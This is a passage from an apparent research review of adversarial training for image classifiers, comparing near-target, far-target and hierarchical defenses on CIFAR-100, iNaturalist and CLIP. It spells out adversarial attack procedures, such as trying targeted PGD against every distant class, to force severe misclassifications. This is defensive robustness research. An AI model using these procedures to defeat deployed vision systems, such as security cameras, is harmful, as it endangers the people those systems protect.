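Clean accuracy falls most on CIFAR-100, the dataset that Abreu and colleagues used. Bunzel also gives a mean loss of 17.5 points for all 38 CIFAR-100 models, using related architectures where he found no exact match. This figure is probably too high, because the gap he lists for the most robust model implies an ordinary accuracy of 95.34%, which is the stand-in architecture's accuracy on CIFAR-10, an easier dataset.

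The most robust CIFAR-100 model is 75.1% accurate on clean images and 44.8% accurate under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. Its ImageNet counterpart reaches 78.8% and 62.1%. Both are much larger than the ResNet50 in the near-target study.

Newer training methods for small networks have improved the trade-off only slightly. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared a dozen methods on CIFAR-100 with a PreActResNet-18, an 18-layer network. Its own method had the best balance, with 56.9% clean accuracy and 28.1% under AutoAttack. A competing method from 2025 reached 56.4% and 27.6%. An ordinarily trained network of this design was 72.9% accurate in Bunzel's comparison, so even the best of these methods lost about 16 points of clean accuracy.

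### The closest figures for near-target training

The best available comparison is again from Ma and colleagues, who used the same architecture and dataset as the near-target study. The first two columns show their results on clean images, and the defended networks were trained against ℓ∞ attacks. The last two columns are differences between those results.

| Training | Fine accuracy | Superclass accuracy | Wrong class, right superclass | Wrong superclass |
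|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.2% | 82.6% | 9.4% | 17.4% |
| Adversarial | 58.6% | 69.8% | 11.2% | 30.2% |
| Far-target | 64.7% | 75.0% | 10.3% | 25.0% |
| TRADES | 57.1% | 67.7% | 10.6% | 32.3% |

Adversarial training lowered fine accuracy on clean images by 14.6 points. Errors that put an image in the wrong superclass account for 12.8 of those points, and additional errors within the right superclass account for the other 1.8. Most of the added mistakes were therefore severe, so the loss is worse than the total alone indicates if mistake severity matters. The TRADES network used β = 9, the most robust setting on CIFAR-10, and Ma and colleagues did not retune it for CIFAR-100. A lower β would probably have preserved more accuracy.

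Far-target training lost 8.5 points of clean accuracy, 58% as much as untargeted training. The proportion was similar under the ℓ2 norm with a budget of 0.5, where far-target training lost 4.5 points and untargeted training lost 8.8. But the far-target network was also less robust. It was 31.4% accurate under a 20-step untargeted attack with that budget, compared with 36.4% for the network trained on untargeted attacks.

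We would expect weaker training attacks to produce both differences, since training on attacks that miss their target is close to ordinary training. Far-target training may therefore have much the same effect as untargeted training with a smaller budget. One could test this by lowering the untargeted budget until both networks had the same clean accuracy and then comparing their robustness, but Ma and colleagues did not do so.

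The effect of weaker attacks also depends on which images get them. Wang, Ye and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with reduced perturbations for images that an attack with a tenth of the usual budget could already fool. Robustness barely changed, and clean accuracy improved when the perturbation was suitably chosen. Reducing the perturbations for the other images sharply lowered robustness. This second group includes images that the network classifies with a wide margin, and far-target attacks probably fail most often on those. That would help explain why far-target training preserved clean accuracy but reduced robustness.

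The saving may not carry over to near targets, which are easier to reach and so should make attacks harder for the network to resist at the same budget. Near-target attacks also exploit the distinctions that fine accuracy depends on. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), a comparison of 18 ImageNet networks, gives the example of dog species, where greater sensitivity to differences can raise accuracy but may also reduce the perturbation needed to fool the network. If the features that separate a bus from a pickup truck are more fragile than those that separate a bus from an oak, near-target training with the original label would force the network to give up more of the features it needs for fine accuracy.

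Most near-target versions also used a larger attack budget, 2.5, compared with 0.5 for the far-target network trained on ℓ2 attacks. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, raising the untargeted budget from 0.25 to 1 increased the loss of clean accuracy from 2.5 to 13.6 points, with only ten classes. Near-target attacks at 2.5 are weaker than untargeted attacks of the same size, but they could still reduce clean accuracy more than far-target attacks at 0.5.

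Split labels add further uncertainty because they train the network less strongly to separate the true class from similar classes. The choice of target may matter little. It had little effect on clean accuracy in Medi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, but with only ten classes, many randomly chosen targets are also classes that the network often confuses with the true one.

### What a final ordinary phase should do

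Ending with 100 epochs of ordinary training should recover much of the lost clean accuracy but remove most of the robustness. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, on the artificial task above, a linear classifier trained to minimize the ordinary loss ends up more than 99% accurate on clean data and less than 1% accurate under attack. Minimizing the loss on attacked data instead gives 95% on both. If training runs to completion, the starting point doesn't affect the final accuracy of such a classifier, so an adversarial first phase would make no difference.

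A deep network can reach many different solutions, and its early training may influence which one it reaches. Experiments with the phases in the opposite order suggest that this influence can last. *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need* (2020) trained networks in the ordinary way and then briefly on attacked images. On ImageNet, the resulting ResNet50 was about as robust as networks from competing methods and had higher clean accuracy. The short final phase changed how the network responded to attacks without erasing the benefit of the ordinary training.

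Adversarial training can also prepare a network for later training. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness*, first trained networks on attacked images without class labels, then fine-tuned them for classification. On CIFAR-10, this improved clean accuracy by 1.3 points and accuracy under attack by 3.8 points over adversarial training from scratch. So starting with adversarial training doesn't have to harm clean accuracy later. The result doesn't show how much robustness would survive a long final phase on clean images alone, which is what matters for staged training.

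The final phase of staged training is half as long as the ordinary network's entire training, so the network has plenty of time to return to fragile features. Its milder mistakes under heavy attack suggest that it kept something from the first phase, but a network can make milder mistakes without resisting attacks any better. Using a staged network as a defense would be unwise until someone measures its accuracy. On clean images, its mistakes were more severe than the ordinary network's, so there was no improvement in severity to offset any clean accuracy it failed to recover.

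### Training time

Abreu and colleagues report that one epoch took about 1 minute for ordinary training and 10 minutes for either kind of adversarial training, on a cluster of NVIDIA V100 graphics processors. Multiplying by the number of epochs gives the approximate total for each network:

| Network | Epochs | Training time | Relative to ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 200 ordinary | 200 minutes | 1 |
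| Adversarial training | 200 adversarial | 2,000 minutes | 10 |
| Near-target, low or high budget | 200 adversarial | 2,000 minutes | 10 |
| Near-target with split labels | 300 adversarial | 3,000 minutes | 15 |
| Staged training | 200 adversarial, 100 ordinary | 2,100 minutes | 10.5 |

The attack accounts for almost all of the extra training time. Each of its ten steps needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, and the weight update needs one more of each, so each batch takes eleven pairs of passes instead of one. Looking up a similar class takes almost no time. The method doesn't slow down the trained network, because the architecture stays the same.

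Zhao and colleagues report similar timings for another set-up in their survey. On a single newer graphics processor, 110 epochs on CIFAR-10 took 24 minutes with ordinary training, 199 with PGD adversarial training and 241 with TRADES.

Single-step attacks can reduce training time considerably. In the same survey, FGSM-MEP took 57 minutes and reached 81.7% clean accuracy and 48.2% under AutoAttack, almost the same as PGD training (82.6% and 48.8%). It saves time by starting each attack from perturbations computed in earlier epochs. Near-target training would need a modified version of this shortcut, because an image's target usually differs from one epoch to the next, and a perturbation computed for the target "pickup truck" is a poor start for an attack toward "train". Single-step training can also fail abruptly. FGSM-RS, also in the survey, took only 40 minutes but finished with 84.2% clean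 accuracy and 0% under attack.

The training times also show how long it would take to fill some of the gaps in the near-target study. At the reported speed, training the ordinary and staged networks three times each would take about 6,900 minutes, or just under five days. The control with 300 epochs of ordinary training would take five hours, and measuring a finished network's clean accuracy requires only one pass over the 10,000 test images.

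## Does it protect against an attacker who aims at a distant class?

No published experiment has tested near-target training against an attacker who wants a severe error. Abreu and colleagues attacked their networks only with untargeted PGD, in which any wrong class counts as a success. In tests of related methods, some networks made milder mistakes under untargeted attacks but were no harder to push toward a distant class, and some were easier to push there.

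### How mild errors can hide severe ones

Suppose the smallest change that makes a network classify a picture of a bus as "pickup truck" has length 1.0, and the smallest that makes it classify the picture as "oak" has length 0.9. An untargeted attack will tend to produce "oak". A new training method then makes the network represent buses and trucks more similarly, so a change of 0.5 is enough for "pickup truck", while "oak" still takes 0.9. The untargeted attack now tends to produce "pickup truck", and every measure of mistake severity improves. But an attacker with a budget of 1.0 who aims at "oak" succeeds as easily as before. The alignment between similar classes that Abreu and colleagues hypothesize could have this effect.

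Ma and colleagues call the severe case a hierarchical adversarial example, in which an attack on a correctly classified image makes the network predict a class outside the true superclass. Mistaking a bus for an oak counts, but mistaking it for a pickup truck does not. How sensible the definition is depends on the hierarchy. Mistaking a bus for a streetcar also counts, because CIFAR-100 puts streetcars in a different superclass, "vehicles 2".

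### Trying every distant class

To find severe errors, Ma and colleagues used an attack that works through all the distant classes in turn:

1. List every fine class outside the true superclass. In CIFAR-100 there are 95.
2. Take one of them as the target *t*, start from a random point inside the ε-ball, and run targeted PGD toward *t*.
3. If the network now predicts *t*, stop. The attack has succeeded.
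4. Otherwise, cross *t* off the list and return to step 2 with another target.

An image survives if all 95 attempts fail. With 200 steps per attempt, a surviving image costs 19,000 steps, so Ma and colleagues ran this attack on 1,000 randomly chosen test images. They ran the untargeted attack on all 10,000. Both columns below use 200 steps and a budget of 8/255 under the ℓ∞ norm:

| Training | Correct superclass under untargeted attack | Survived the attack on every distant class |
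|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.9% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 37.0% | 24.0% |
| Far-target | 40.8% | 21.0% |
| TRADES | 41.3% | 28.8% |

The ordinary network put a quarter of the images in the correct superclass under the untargeted attack, but none of them under the stronger attack. Those images had stayed in the correct superclass only because the untargeted attack wasn't designed to move them out of it.

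Far-target training looked 3.8 points better than adversarial training under the untargeted attack but 3.0 points worse under the stronger attack. This is surprising because far-target training uses attacks toward distant classes. One likely reason is that it draws each target at random. Over 200 epochs, each image is paired with each of its 95 targets only about twice, and most of those targets are hard to reach. The attacker in the test needs only one target that works. Untargeted training attacks follow the network's current weak points, so they move toward a distant class when it is the easiest to reach.

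The 3-point gap is not conclusive by itself. With 1,000 images, each survival rate has a standard error of about 1.3 or 1.4 points, and the difference between two independent samples has a standard error of about 1.9 points. The other comparisons mostly point the same way. Under the ℓ2 norm with a budget of 0.5, 42.9% of images survived for the adversarially trained network and 38.5% for the far-target one, a gap of about two standard errors. With an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, the two networks were about equal, at 43.3% and 43.5%. Far-target training therefore shows no advantage against the attacker it seems designed for, and may do worse.

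Ma and colleagues found a much larger reversal when they changed the training loss. They added a second cross-entropy term for the superclass, whose probability is the sum of the probabilities of its fine classes:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{fine}} + L_{\text{superclass}}$$

If a network gives four classes probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, and the first two form one superclass and the last two another, the superclasses get 0.6 and 0.4. The second term penalizes any probability assigned outside the true superclass. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training with this loss raised superclass accuracy under an untargeted attack from 84.1% to 87.4%, but survival under the attack on every distant class fell from 77.4% to 22.3%.

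The paper doesn't explain why the fall was so large, and it reports only one network of each kind. But near-target training with split labels also changes the loss so that some wrong classes count as better than others. It could therefore have the same kind of weakness, even if it improves results under untargeted attacks.

Because a better attack might defeat still more images, Ma and colleagues recommend judging a network by whichever attack gives the lowest figure.

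### A few likely targets are nearly enough

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2022), in *Superclass Adversarial Attack*, repeated the attack with a different architecture, the WideResNet, and added 5,000 ImageNet images. They also looked for faster versions. One version sorts the distant classes by the score that the network gives them on the original picture and tries the highest first. Another makes a single attempt, using a loss that covers all the classes in the true superclass at once. The table shows the superclass accuracy of their adversarially trained networks, with a budget of 8/255 and 100 steps:

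| Attack | CIFAR-100 | Time | ImageNet | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | – | 64.2% | – |
| Untargeted | 43.1% | 2 min | 26.1% | 2 min |
| Likeliest distant class | 28.2% | 1 min | 27.5% | 2 min |
| Five likeliest distant classes | 25.7% | 7 min | 21.9% | 9 min |
| Every distant class, likeliest first | 25.4% | 138 min | 20.6% | 1,530 min |
| Every distant class, in a fixed order | 25.4% | 170 min | 20.6% | 2,030 min |
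| Single attempt, best loss | 26.3% | 1 min | 21.7% | 2 min |

On CIFAR-100, as in Ma and colleagues' results, an untargeted attack greatly overstates how well an adversarially trained network keeps images in the right superclass. The overstatement is smaller on ImageNet, where superclasses contain fewer than two classes on average, so even an untargeted attack usually leaves the superclass. The ordinary networks fell to 0% on both datasets, even when the attacker tried only the most likely distant class.

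Attacks aimed at the five most likely distant classes do almost as much damage as attacks aimed at all 95. The network is therefore vulnerable mostly to attacks aimed at distant classes that already have relatively high scores. This supports the explanation for why far-target training did poorly, because a target drawn uniformly from the 95 is one of the five most likely only about once in 19 draws.

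Kumano and colleagues also suggest using the single attempt in adversarial training, because it takes about as long as an untargeted attack. A trainer could then defend the superclass directly, without choosing a target for each image.

### Separate networks for superclasses and fine classes

Ma and colleagues' own defense divides the task among several networks. For CIFAR-100, one coarse network chooses among the 20 superclasses, and 20 fine networks each choose among the five classes of one superclass. The design multiplies their outputs:

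$$P(y \mid x) = P(z \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, z)$$

Here *z* is the superclass that contains the fine class *y*. If the coarse network gives "vehicles 1" a probability of 0.8 and the fine network for that superclass gives "bus" 0.7, then "bus" gets 0.56. Ma and colleagues trained the coarse network on all the images and each fine network only on images from its own superclass, using either adversarial training or TRADES. They intended the robust coarse network to protect against severe errors and the fine networks to tell similar classes apart.

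| Dataset and training | Survival, single network | Survival, divided design | Change in clean fine accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, adversarial | 24.0% | 24.4% | −10.1 points |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 28.8% | 28.9% | −10.5 points |
| 25-class subset, adversarial | 42.2% | 52.3% | −4.5 points |
| 25-class subset, TRADES | 48.0% | 59.0% | −3.8 points |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 72.0% | 79.5% | −4.5 points |
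| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 79.8% | 81.2% | −1.9 points |

The 0.4-point improvement on CIFAR-100 amounts to four images out of 1,000, well within a standard error of about 1.9 points, although Ma and colleagues call it significant. The divided design also lost ten points of clean accuracy and used about four times as many parameters, with 103 million across its 21 small networks compared with 25.6 million in the single ResNet50. On the 25-class subset, which has five superclasses, the gains of more than ten points are too large to be explained by sampling error, so the divided design may help when there are few superclasses.

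The multiplication rule suggests one reason why more superclasses could make the defense less effective. Suppose that, for an attacked picture of a bus, the coarse network gives 0.5 to "vehicles 1" and 0.4 to "trees". The vehicle network gives "bus" 0.4 and spreads the rest evenly, so "bus" gets 0.20 overall. The tree network wasn't trained on buses and could give "oak" 0.9. "Oak" would then get 0.36 and be the final prediction, even though the coarse network ranked the superclasses correctly. An attacker has 19 such networks to exploit for each picture in the full CIFAR-100 dataset, but only four in the 25-class subset.

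One of Ma and colleagues' experiments fits this explanation. Under 20-step attacks, the adversarially trained design classified 30.0% of images correctly when the attacker used only its coarse network, but 25.8% when the attacker used the whole design. With TRADES, the two figures were almost equal, at 29.4% and 29.2%.

The coarse stage can also be a weak point, even when its accuracy is high. *Explainable Adversarial Attacks on Coarse-to-Fine Classifiers* (2025) describes attacks on a design whose first stage sorts ImageNet pictures into eight broad groups with 96% accuracy. In one example, the attack reduced the relevance of the pixels showing a car and increased the relevance of those showing the person inside. The first stage's output then changed from "vehicle" to "clothes".

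### Near, distant and parent-node attacks

Jeanneret and colleagues designed three attacks for iNaturalist-H, which groups 1,010 species of plants, animals and other organisms by genus, family, order and so on, up to three kingdoms. This hierarchy is deeper than that of CIFAR-100.

The first two attacks are untargeted but compare the true class *y* with only some of the other classes. Let *S* be the set of classes in the comparison, including *y*. The attacker raises the loss

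$$L_S = -\log\frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{j\in S} e^{z_j}}$$

In the near attack, *S* contains the classes whose lowest common ancestor with *y* has height at most *h*. In the distant attack, *S* contains *y* and the classes for which that height is at least *h*. At *h* = 1, *S* includes every class, so the distant attack is ordinary PGD.

The third attack aims at a parent node. It replaces each species with its ancestor at height *h* and tries to make the network choose the wrong ancestor. An ancestor's score is the highest score among its species.

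For a picture of a bus, a distant attack that leaves trucks out of the comparison raises the score of "oak" relative to "bus". It doesn't account for the score of "pickup truck", which may end up highest, in which case the model makes a mild mistake. A parent-node attack on vehicles lowers the score of whichever vehicle ranks highest. If "pickup truck" overtakes "bus", the attack lowers "pickup truck" instead, so it still pushes the model toward a severe mistake.

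The results fit this difference. Parent-node attacks succeeded less often than ordinary PGD, but when they did succeed, the mistakes they caused were on average 0.86 to 1.67 levels more severe, depending on the height. Near attacks were the most successful of the three, and at heights of 5 and 6 they lowered accuracy very slightly more than ordinary PGD did.

### Learning the broad groups first

Jeanneret and colleagues propose a training curriculum as a defense. A ResNet-18 first learns to tell the three kingdoms apart, then moves down the tree one level at a time to species. At each change of level, every new class starts with a copy of its parent's output weights, so all the genera in a family, for example, start with the same weights, and training then separates them. The changes come after 2%, 4%, 6%, 15%, 25% and 35% of training, and the network trains on species for the remaining 65%.

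The network trains on attacked images at every level. To save time, Jeanneret and colleagues chose free adversarial training, which uses each backward pass both to improve the attack and to update the weights. It repeats this several times on each batch of images.

They tested the networks with budgets of 4/255, 6/255 and 8/255 and reported these average gains on the test set:

| Attack | Gain in accuracy under attack | Fall in mistake severity |
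|---|---|---|
| Near classes | 1.45 points | 0.18 levels |
| Distant classes | 1.72 points | 0.16 levels |
| Parent nodes | 1.91 points | 0.16 levels |

The selected curriculum networks were trained with eight repeats of each batch, and the networks they were compared with were trained with six. This difference probably doesn't explain the gains. The settings for both kinds of network were chosen from the same range, and in a separate comparison with eight repeats for both, the curriculum still raised accuracy under ordinary PGD from 11.1% to 12.2%.

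The severity figures are harder to interpret because they include mistakes that no attack caused. Jeanneret and colleagues attacked only the pictures that a network classified correctly, but they averaged severity over every picture it got wrong. On iNaturalist-H, the network trained at 4/255 without the curriculum already misclassified 68.6% of the unaltered validation pictures, so most of the mistakes in its average were there before the attack.

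Their tables contain enough information to separate the two kinds. Let *e*₀ and *s*₀ be the error rate and severity on clean images, and *e*₁ and *s*₁ the same quantities after the attack. The severity of the mistakes that the attack caused is then

$$s_{\text{attack}} = \frac{e_1 s_1 - e_0 s_0}{e_1 - e_0}$$

The next table applies this to the validation results for attacks at height 3. Each cell gives the figure for the network without the curriculum, then the figure for the network with it.

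| Attack | Accuracy at 4/255 | Severity of all mistakes, 4/255 | Severity of mistakes from the attack, 4/255 | Severity of mistakes from the attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near classes | 13.8%, 15.4% | 3.02, 2.86 | 2.28, 2.17 | 2.52, 2.52 |
| Distant classes | 15.1%, 16.5% | 3.33, 3.19 | 3.83, 3.81 | 3.96, 4.02 |
| Parent nodes | 16.4%, 17.6% | 3.41, 3.27 | 4.32, 4.28 | 4.50, 4.50 |

Successful distant or parent-node attacks caused equally severe mistakes with and without the curriculum, to within rounding. The reported fall in severity came mainly from mistakes on unaltered pictures, where average severity fell from 3.21 to 3.04 at 4/255 and from 3.76 to 3.49 at 8/255.

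The curriculum did make attacks succeed a little less often. Under the distant attack at 8/255, 32% of the pictures that had been classified correctly before the attack stayed correct with the curriculum, compared with 27% without it. But when an attack succeeded, the error was as severe as it was without the curriculum.

### CLIP models in 2026

More recent work studies the same question in CLIP, which classifies a picture by comparing it with short texts such as "This is a photo of a wolf" and choosing the best match. Across 15 datasets, the original model's average accuracy falls from 64.9% on clean images to 7.2% under a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of only 1/255. Several groups have therefore fine-tuned it with attacks on the fine classes.

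Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*, found that three models fine-tuned in this way remained weak against attacks on the superclass, one level up the hierarchy. Such an attack might try to make a model place a horse outside the group "equine", which also contains the zebra. These attacks also often made the models get the fine class wrong.

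Their remedy uses every level of the hierarchy in both the attack and the training:

1. For each class, follow its path up the hierarchy, for example from wolf to canine, mammal and animal, and write a short text for each step.
2. Represent each class in a batch by an average of its images, and each superclass by an average of its classes.
3. Search for a single change to each image that raises the losses at all levels together. The fine class has a weight of 1, and the weights fall in equal steps to 1/6 at the highest of the five levels above it.
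4. Update the model so that the attacked images match the right text at every level.

The attack also makes small changes to the numerical representation of the text. The model compares images and texts in hyperbolic space, a curved space in which distances grow rapidly toward the edge. General classes such as "animal" lie near the center, and the many specific classes lie further out, where there is more room.

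Dong and colleagues fine-tuned the model on ImageNet and tested it on ImageNet and 14 other datasets without further training. These are the averages, using the same PGD attack as before:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 64.9% | 7.2% |
| TeCoA (2023) | 52.6% | 38.9% |
| FARE (2024) | 59.7% | 37.9% |
| AoS (2025) | 61.7% | 43.9% |
| Hierarchical fine-tuning | 62.1% | 44.3% |
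| Hierarchical fine-tuning, five hierarchies | 62.5% | 45.4% |

The hierarchical model improves on TeCoA by a wide margin, but with one hierarchy it leads AoS by only about half a point on each measure. All of these models do poorly under larger changes. The hierarchical model's accuracy was 9.9% at 4/255, which is half the budget in most of the CIFAR-100 tests.

For severe errors, the superclass results matter more. Dong and colleagues compared TeCoA with two hierarchical versions, one in ordinary Euclidean space and one in hyperbolic space, using AutoAttack:

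| Model | Fine class, clean | Fine class, attacked | Superclass, clean | Superclass, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 52.6% | 37.6% | 61.8% | 47.2% |
| Hierarchical, Euclidean | 53.2% | 38.2% | 68.3% | 55.4% |
| Hierarchical, hyperbolic | 62.1% | 42.7% | 71.7% | 57.1% |

Hierarchical training raised superclass accuracy under attack by 9.9 points. Adding the superclasses without changing the geometry accounted for 8.2 of those points. Part of the gain reflects better accuracy on clean images. The attack left 76% of TeCoA's correct superclass answers intact, compared with 81% for the Euclidean version and 80% for the hyperbolic one.

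By this measure, TeCoA was not especially weak at the superclass level, because the attack on fine classes left only 71% of its correct answers intact. The table shows that training on superclasses helps, but not that training on fine classes makes a model unusually vulnerable at the superclass level. A prediction in the wrong superclass is also not always a severe error in this hierarchy. For example, a model that mistakes a horse for a cow has missed the superclass "equine", but both are large hoofed animals.

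In another experiment, Dong and colleagues kept the rest of their method and changed only the attacks used in fine-tuning:

| Attacks in fine-tuning | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Time per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine classes only | 60.3% | 40.2% | 70 min |
| A separate attack for each level | 61.4% | 40.9% | 154 min |
| One attack on all levels together | 62.1% | 42.7% | 73 min |

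Using the hierarchy to design the attacks therefore improved accuracy with and without an attack, and required almost no extra computation. The improvement depended somewhat on a sensible hierarchy. When Dong and colleagues assigned 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes to random superclasses, accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack fell from 44.6% to 43.1%.

Their attacks push an image away from its true class and all of its superclasses at once, so the model learns directly to resist severe errors. A near-target attack pulls the image toward a similar class, usually without pushing it out of its superclasses.

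### What to expect from near-target training

Staged training would probably do little to protect against a distant-class attack, because its final phase of ordinary training should remove most of the robustness gained earlier. Ordinarily trained networks fell to 0% accuracy under such attacks in the experiments of both Ma and colleagues and Kumano and colleagues.

The versions without a final ordinary phase are harder to predict. Based on Wang and Zhang's CIFAR-10 results, near-target training might protect better than far-target training against an attacker who aims at a distant class. But near-target training uses only five fixed targets, so it could leave weaknesses toward other classes uncorrected.

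Abreu and colleagues say they aim for milder mistakes in both adversarial and natural conditions, and they contrast their method with the work of Ma and colleagues, which focuses on protection from adversarial examples. They did not present it as a defense against an attacker who aims at a distant class. The lack of a test against such an attacker matters little for a robot that works in a dim room, because blur and poor lighting aren't aimed at any class. It matters much more where someone might gain from a particular severe error, such as a person who wants a camera to miss an intruder. The near-target results give no reason to rely on the method in such cases.

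## What happens when similar meaning does not go with similar looks?

Classes that are close in meaning usually also look alike and are fairly harmless to confuse, and near-target training relies on this. When this isn't true, the method may encourage the wrong mistakes or have little effect. Abreu and colleagues raised the problem at the end of their 2022 paper and tried a different technique to address it in 2023.

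### Meaning, appearance and cost

In 2022, Abreu and colleagues gave the example of a home robot sent to fetch cough syrup. Prescription drugs are closer to cough syrup in meaning than apple juice is, but a robot that brought the drugs might lose more of its owner's trust than one that brought the juice. They take this as a case where it may be better to align a class with one that looks similar. Their 2023 paper opens with the opposite case, a system that separates child-safe objects from hazardous ones. A spoon looks like a knife, but confusing the two could cause harm. Neither similar meaning nor similar appearance reliably indicates how harmful a mistake would be.

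| Mistake | Close in meaning? | Close in appearance? | Costly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cough syrup taken for prescription drugs | yes | less so | yes |
| Cough syrup taken for apple juice | no | yes | less so |
| Knife taken for a spoon | yes, as cutlery | yes | yes, near children |
| Melanoma taken for a harmless mole | yes, as skin growths | often | yes |
| Brain coral taken for jackfruit | no | yes | depends on the use |

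The melanoma case comes from *H²EDL*, which contrasts it with confusing two subtypes of mole.

The harm from confusing two classes can also depend on which one is mistaken for the other. In another example from the 2022 paper, a robot mistakes a phone for a plate and ruins the phone in the dishwasher. The reverse mistake would only leave a plate unwashed. A class tree can't represent this difference because the distance between two classes is the same in both directions.

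Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020), in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, measured meaning and appearance separately for four ImageNet networks under attack. They used a WordNet similarity score for meaning and compared each class's weights in the network's last layer for appearance. The second measure shows how alike two classes are to the network, not to a person. Brain coral and jackfruit score 0.46 for meaning, which is unremarkable because half of all pairs score above 0.4. Their learned likeness is 0.23, which is high because 95% of pairs score below 0.1. An attack that looks for the smallest change needed to fool a network caused a picture of one to be classified as the other. Backgrounds can also make classes with different meanings alike to a network. One network treated eggnog and mixing bowls as alike because photographs of eggnog usually include a bowl.

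Such cases were uncommon. The classes a network ranked highest for a picture were generally similar in both meaning and appearance. In *Semantic Depth Matters*, Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski (2025) also tested eight network designs on CIFAR-100 and a small version of ImageNet, and found that networks trained only on labeled pictures learned fairly specific groupings that also exist in WordNet. Classes that are close in WordNet therefore often look alike, so any benefit from aiming attacks at them could come from their visual similarity.

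### Shuffling the class hierarchy

To separate the two, Bertinetto and colleagues rearranged the class tree at random and repeated their experiments. They used soft labels and a loss that weights errors by their level in the tree. These are their results with the real tree, which covers 1,010 species:

| Training | Error rate | Mistake severity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.0% | 2.43 |
| Soft labels, narrow spread | 44.0% | 2.35 |
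| Soft labels, wide spread | 55.5% | 2.10 |
| Hierarchical loss, weak | 44.0% | 2.33 |
| Hierarchical loss, strong | 52.1% | 2.16 |

With the shuffled tree, mistakes became much more severe. The paper plots the results without listing values, but Bertinetto and colleagues call the extent of the deterioration remarkable. A 608-class subset of ImageNet showed a similar trend. They concluded that the data may limit how far such methods can enforce relations a user has chosen.

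Part of the deterioration comes from how mistakes are scored. A network tends to confuse classes that look alike, and shuffling the tree scatters those classes. On CIFAR-100, Ma and colleagues' accuracy figures imply that about 35% of an ordinary network's mistakes on clean images fall within the correct superclass. With classes regrouped at random, the expected share would be 4%, and the mean height of the mistakes would rise from 1.65 to 1.96 without any change in the network's predictions. Judging a training method on a shuffled tree therefore requires comparing it with an ordinary network scored on the same tree.

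A second finding is harder to attribute to how mistakes are measured. At several settings, the shuffled tree gave a lower error rate than the real one. Bertinetto and colleagues speculate that a tree tied to appearance prevents the network from exploiting correlations that raise accuracy but generalize poorly. A simpler explanation may be that soft labels from the real tree raise the scores of similar-looking classes, the ones most likely to overtake the correct answer. For a picture of a bus, giving some probability to "pickup truck" is more likely to cause an error than giving it to "oak".

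Shi (2026), in *What Drives Hierarchy-Aware Image Retrieval?*, avoided the yardstick problem by scoring every network against the true taxonomy. He trained a small network on top of a fixed image model to place photographs of related birds close together. He then tested how early related birds appeared in search results, using groups of birds that were absent from training. The scores run from 0 to 1:

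| Labels used in training | Finding the same class | Finding related classes |
|---|---|---|
| Classes only | 0.672 | 0.307 |
| True taxonomy | 0.546 | 0.390 |
| Shuffled taxonomy | 0.587 | 0.222 |

A false taxonomy was worse than none for finding related birds, but it did less damage than the true taxonomy when the task was to find the same class, much as in Bertinetto and colleagues' experiment. Shi used only one shuffle and let the length of training vary, so the sizes of the gaps are approximate.

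False groups can also lower accuracy. *SEAL* (2025) describes a method for sorting photographs into categories, some of which have no labeled examples. Its accuracy on birds was 66.2% with true groups, 51.2% when half were random and 30.3% when all were. The loss may be larger here because the method needs the groups to find unlabeled categories. False groups can make mistakes more severe outside vision too. *Leveraging Hierarchical Structures for Few-Shot Musical Instrument Recognition* (2021) compares training on a standard tree of instruments with training on ten random trees. The model trained on the best random tree classified instruments as well as the one trained on the standard tree, but its mistakes were much more severe, even when severity was measured on that random tree.

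*Probing clustering in neural network representations* (2023) suggests why false groups have little effect on severity. If the members of a group share few visual features, a network may find it simplest to predict the group by learning separate features for each member. It can learn that roses and lions belong to "group C" without representing them as alike.

Nobody has published a test of near-target training where similar meaning does not go with similar looks. In 2022, Abreu and colleagues listed this as a question worth exploring. In 2023, they wrote that their earlier study had found similar behavior in this case, but the 2022 paper reports no such experiment.

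### Hybrid pictures in place of pixel attacks

For the 2023 study, Abreu and colleagues took five CIFAR-100 superclasses and dealt their 25 classes into new groups, each with one class from every superclass:

| Original superclass | Group A | Group B | Group C | Group D | Group E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower | orchid | poppy | rose | sunflower | tulip |
| Furniture | bed | chair | couch | table | wardrobe |
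| Insect | bee | beetle | butterfly | caterpillar | cockroach |
| Carnivore | bear | leopard | lion | tiger | wolf |
| Vehicle | bicycle | bus | motorcycle | pickup truck | train |

Classes in the same column count as similar in meaning, although the columns are arbitrary, and classes in the same row look alike. The aim was to make a network treat a butterfly and a couch as related.

The researchers replaced pixel attacks with MagicMix, a technique that blends two concepts using a diffusion model, a kind of image generator that can follow a text prompt. The procedure has four steps:

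1. For each training picture, generate four hybrids, one toward each other class in its assigned group. A butterfly picture is blended with the prompts "couch", "lion", "rose" and "motorcycle".
2. Set the mix strength, which controls how far the hybrid moves toward the prompt, to 0.5 or 0.75.
3. Whenever a picture comes up in training, add a randomly chosen hybrid made from the same class, with a probability of 25% or 50%.
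4. Label the hybrid half as its original class and half as the class in the prompt.

With 500 training pictures per class, this makes 50,000 hybrids from 12,500 originals. The probability in step 3 keeps the hybrids from swamping the real photographs. Abreu and colleagues trained four networks, one for each combination of the two probabilities and two strengths, and compared them with an ordinary network. All were ResNet50s trained for 100 epochs.

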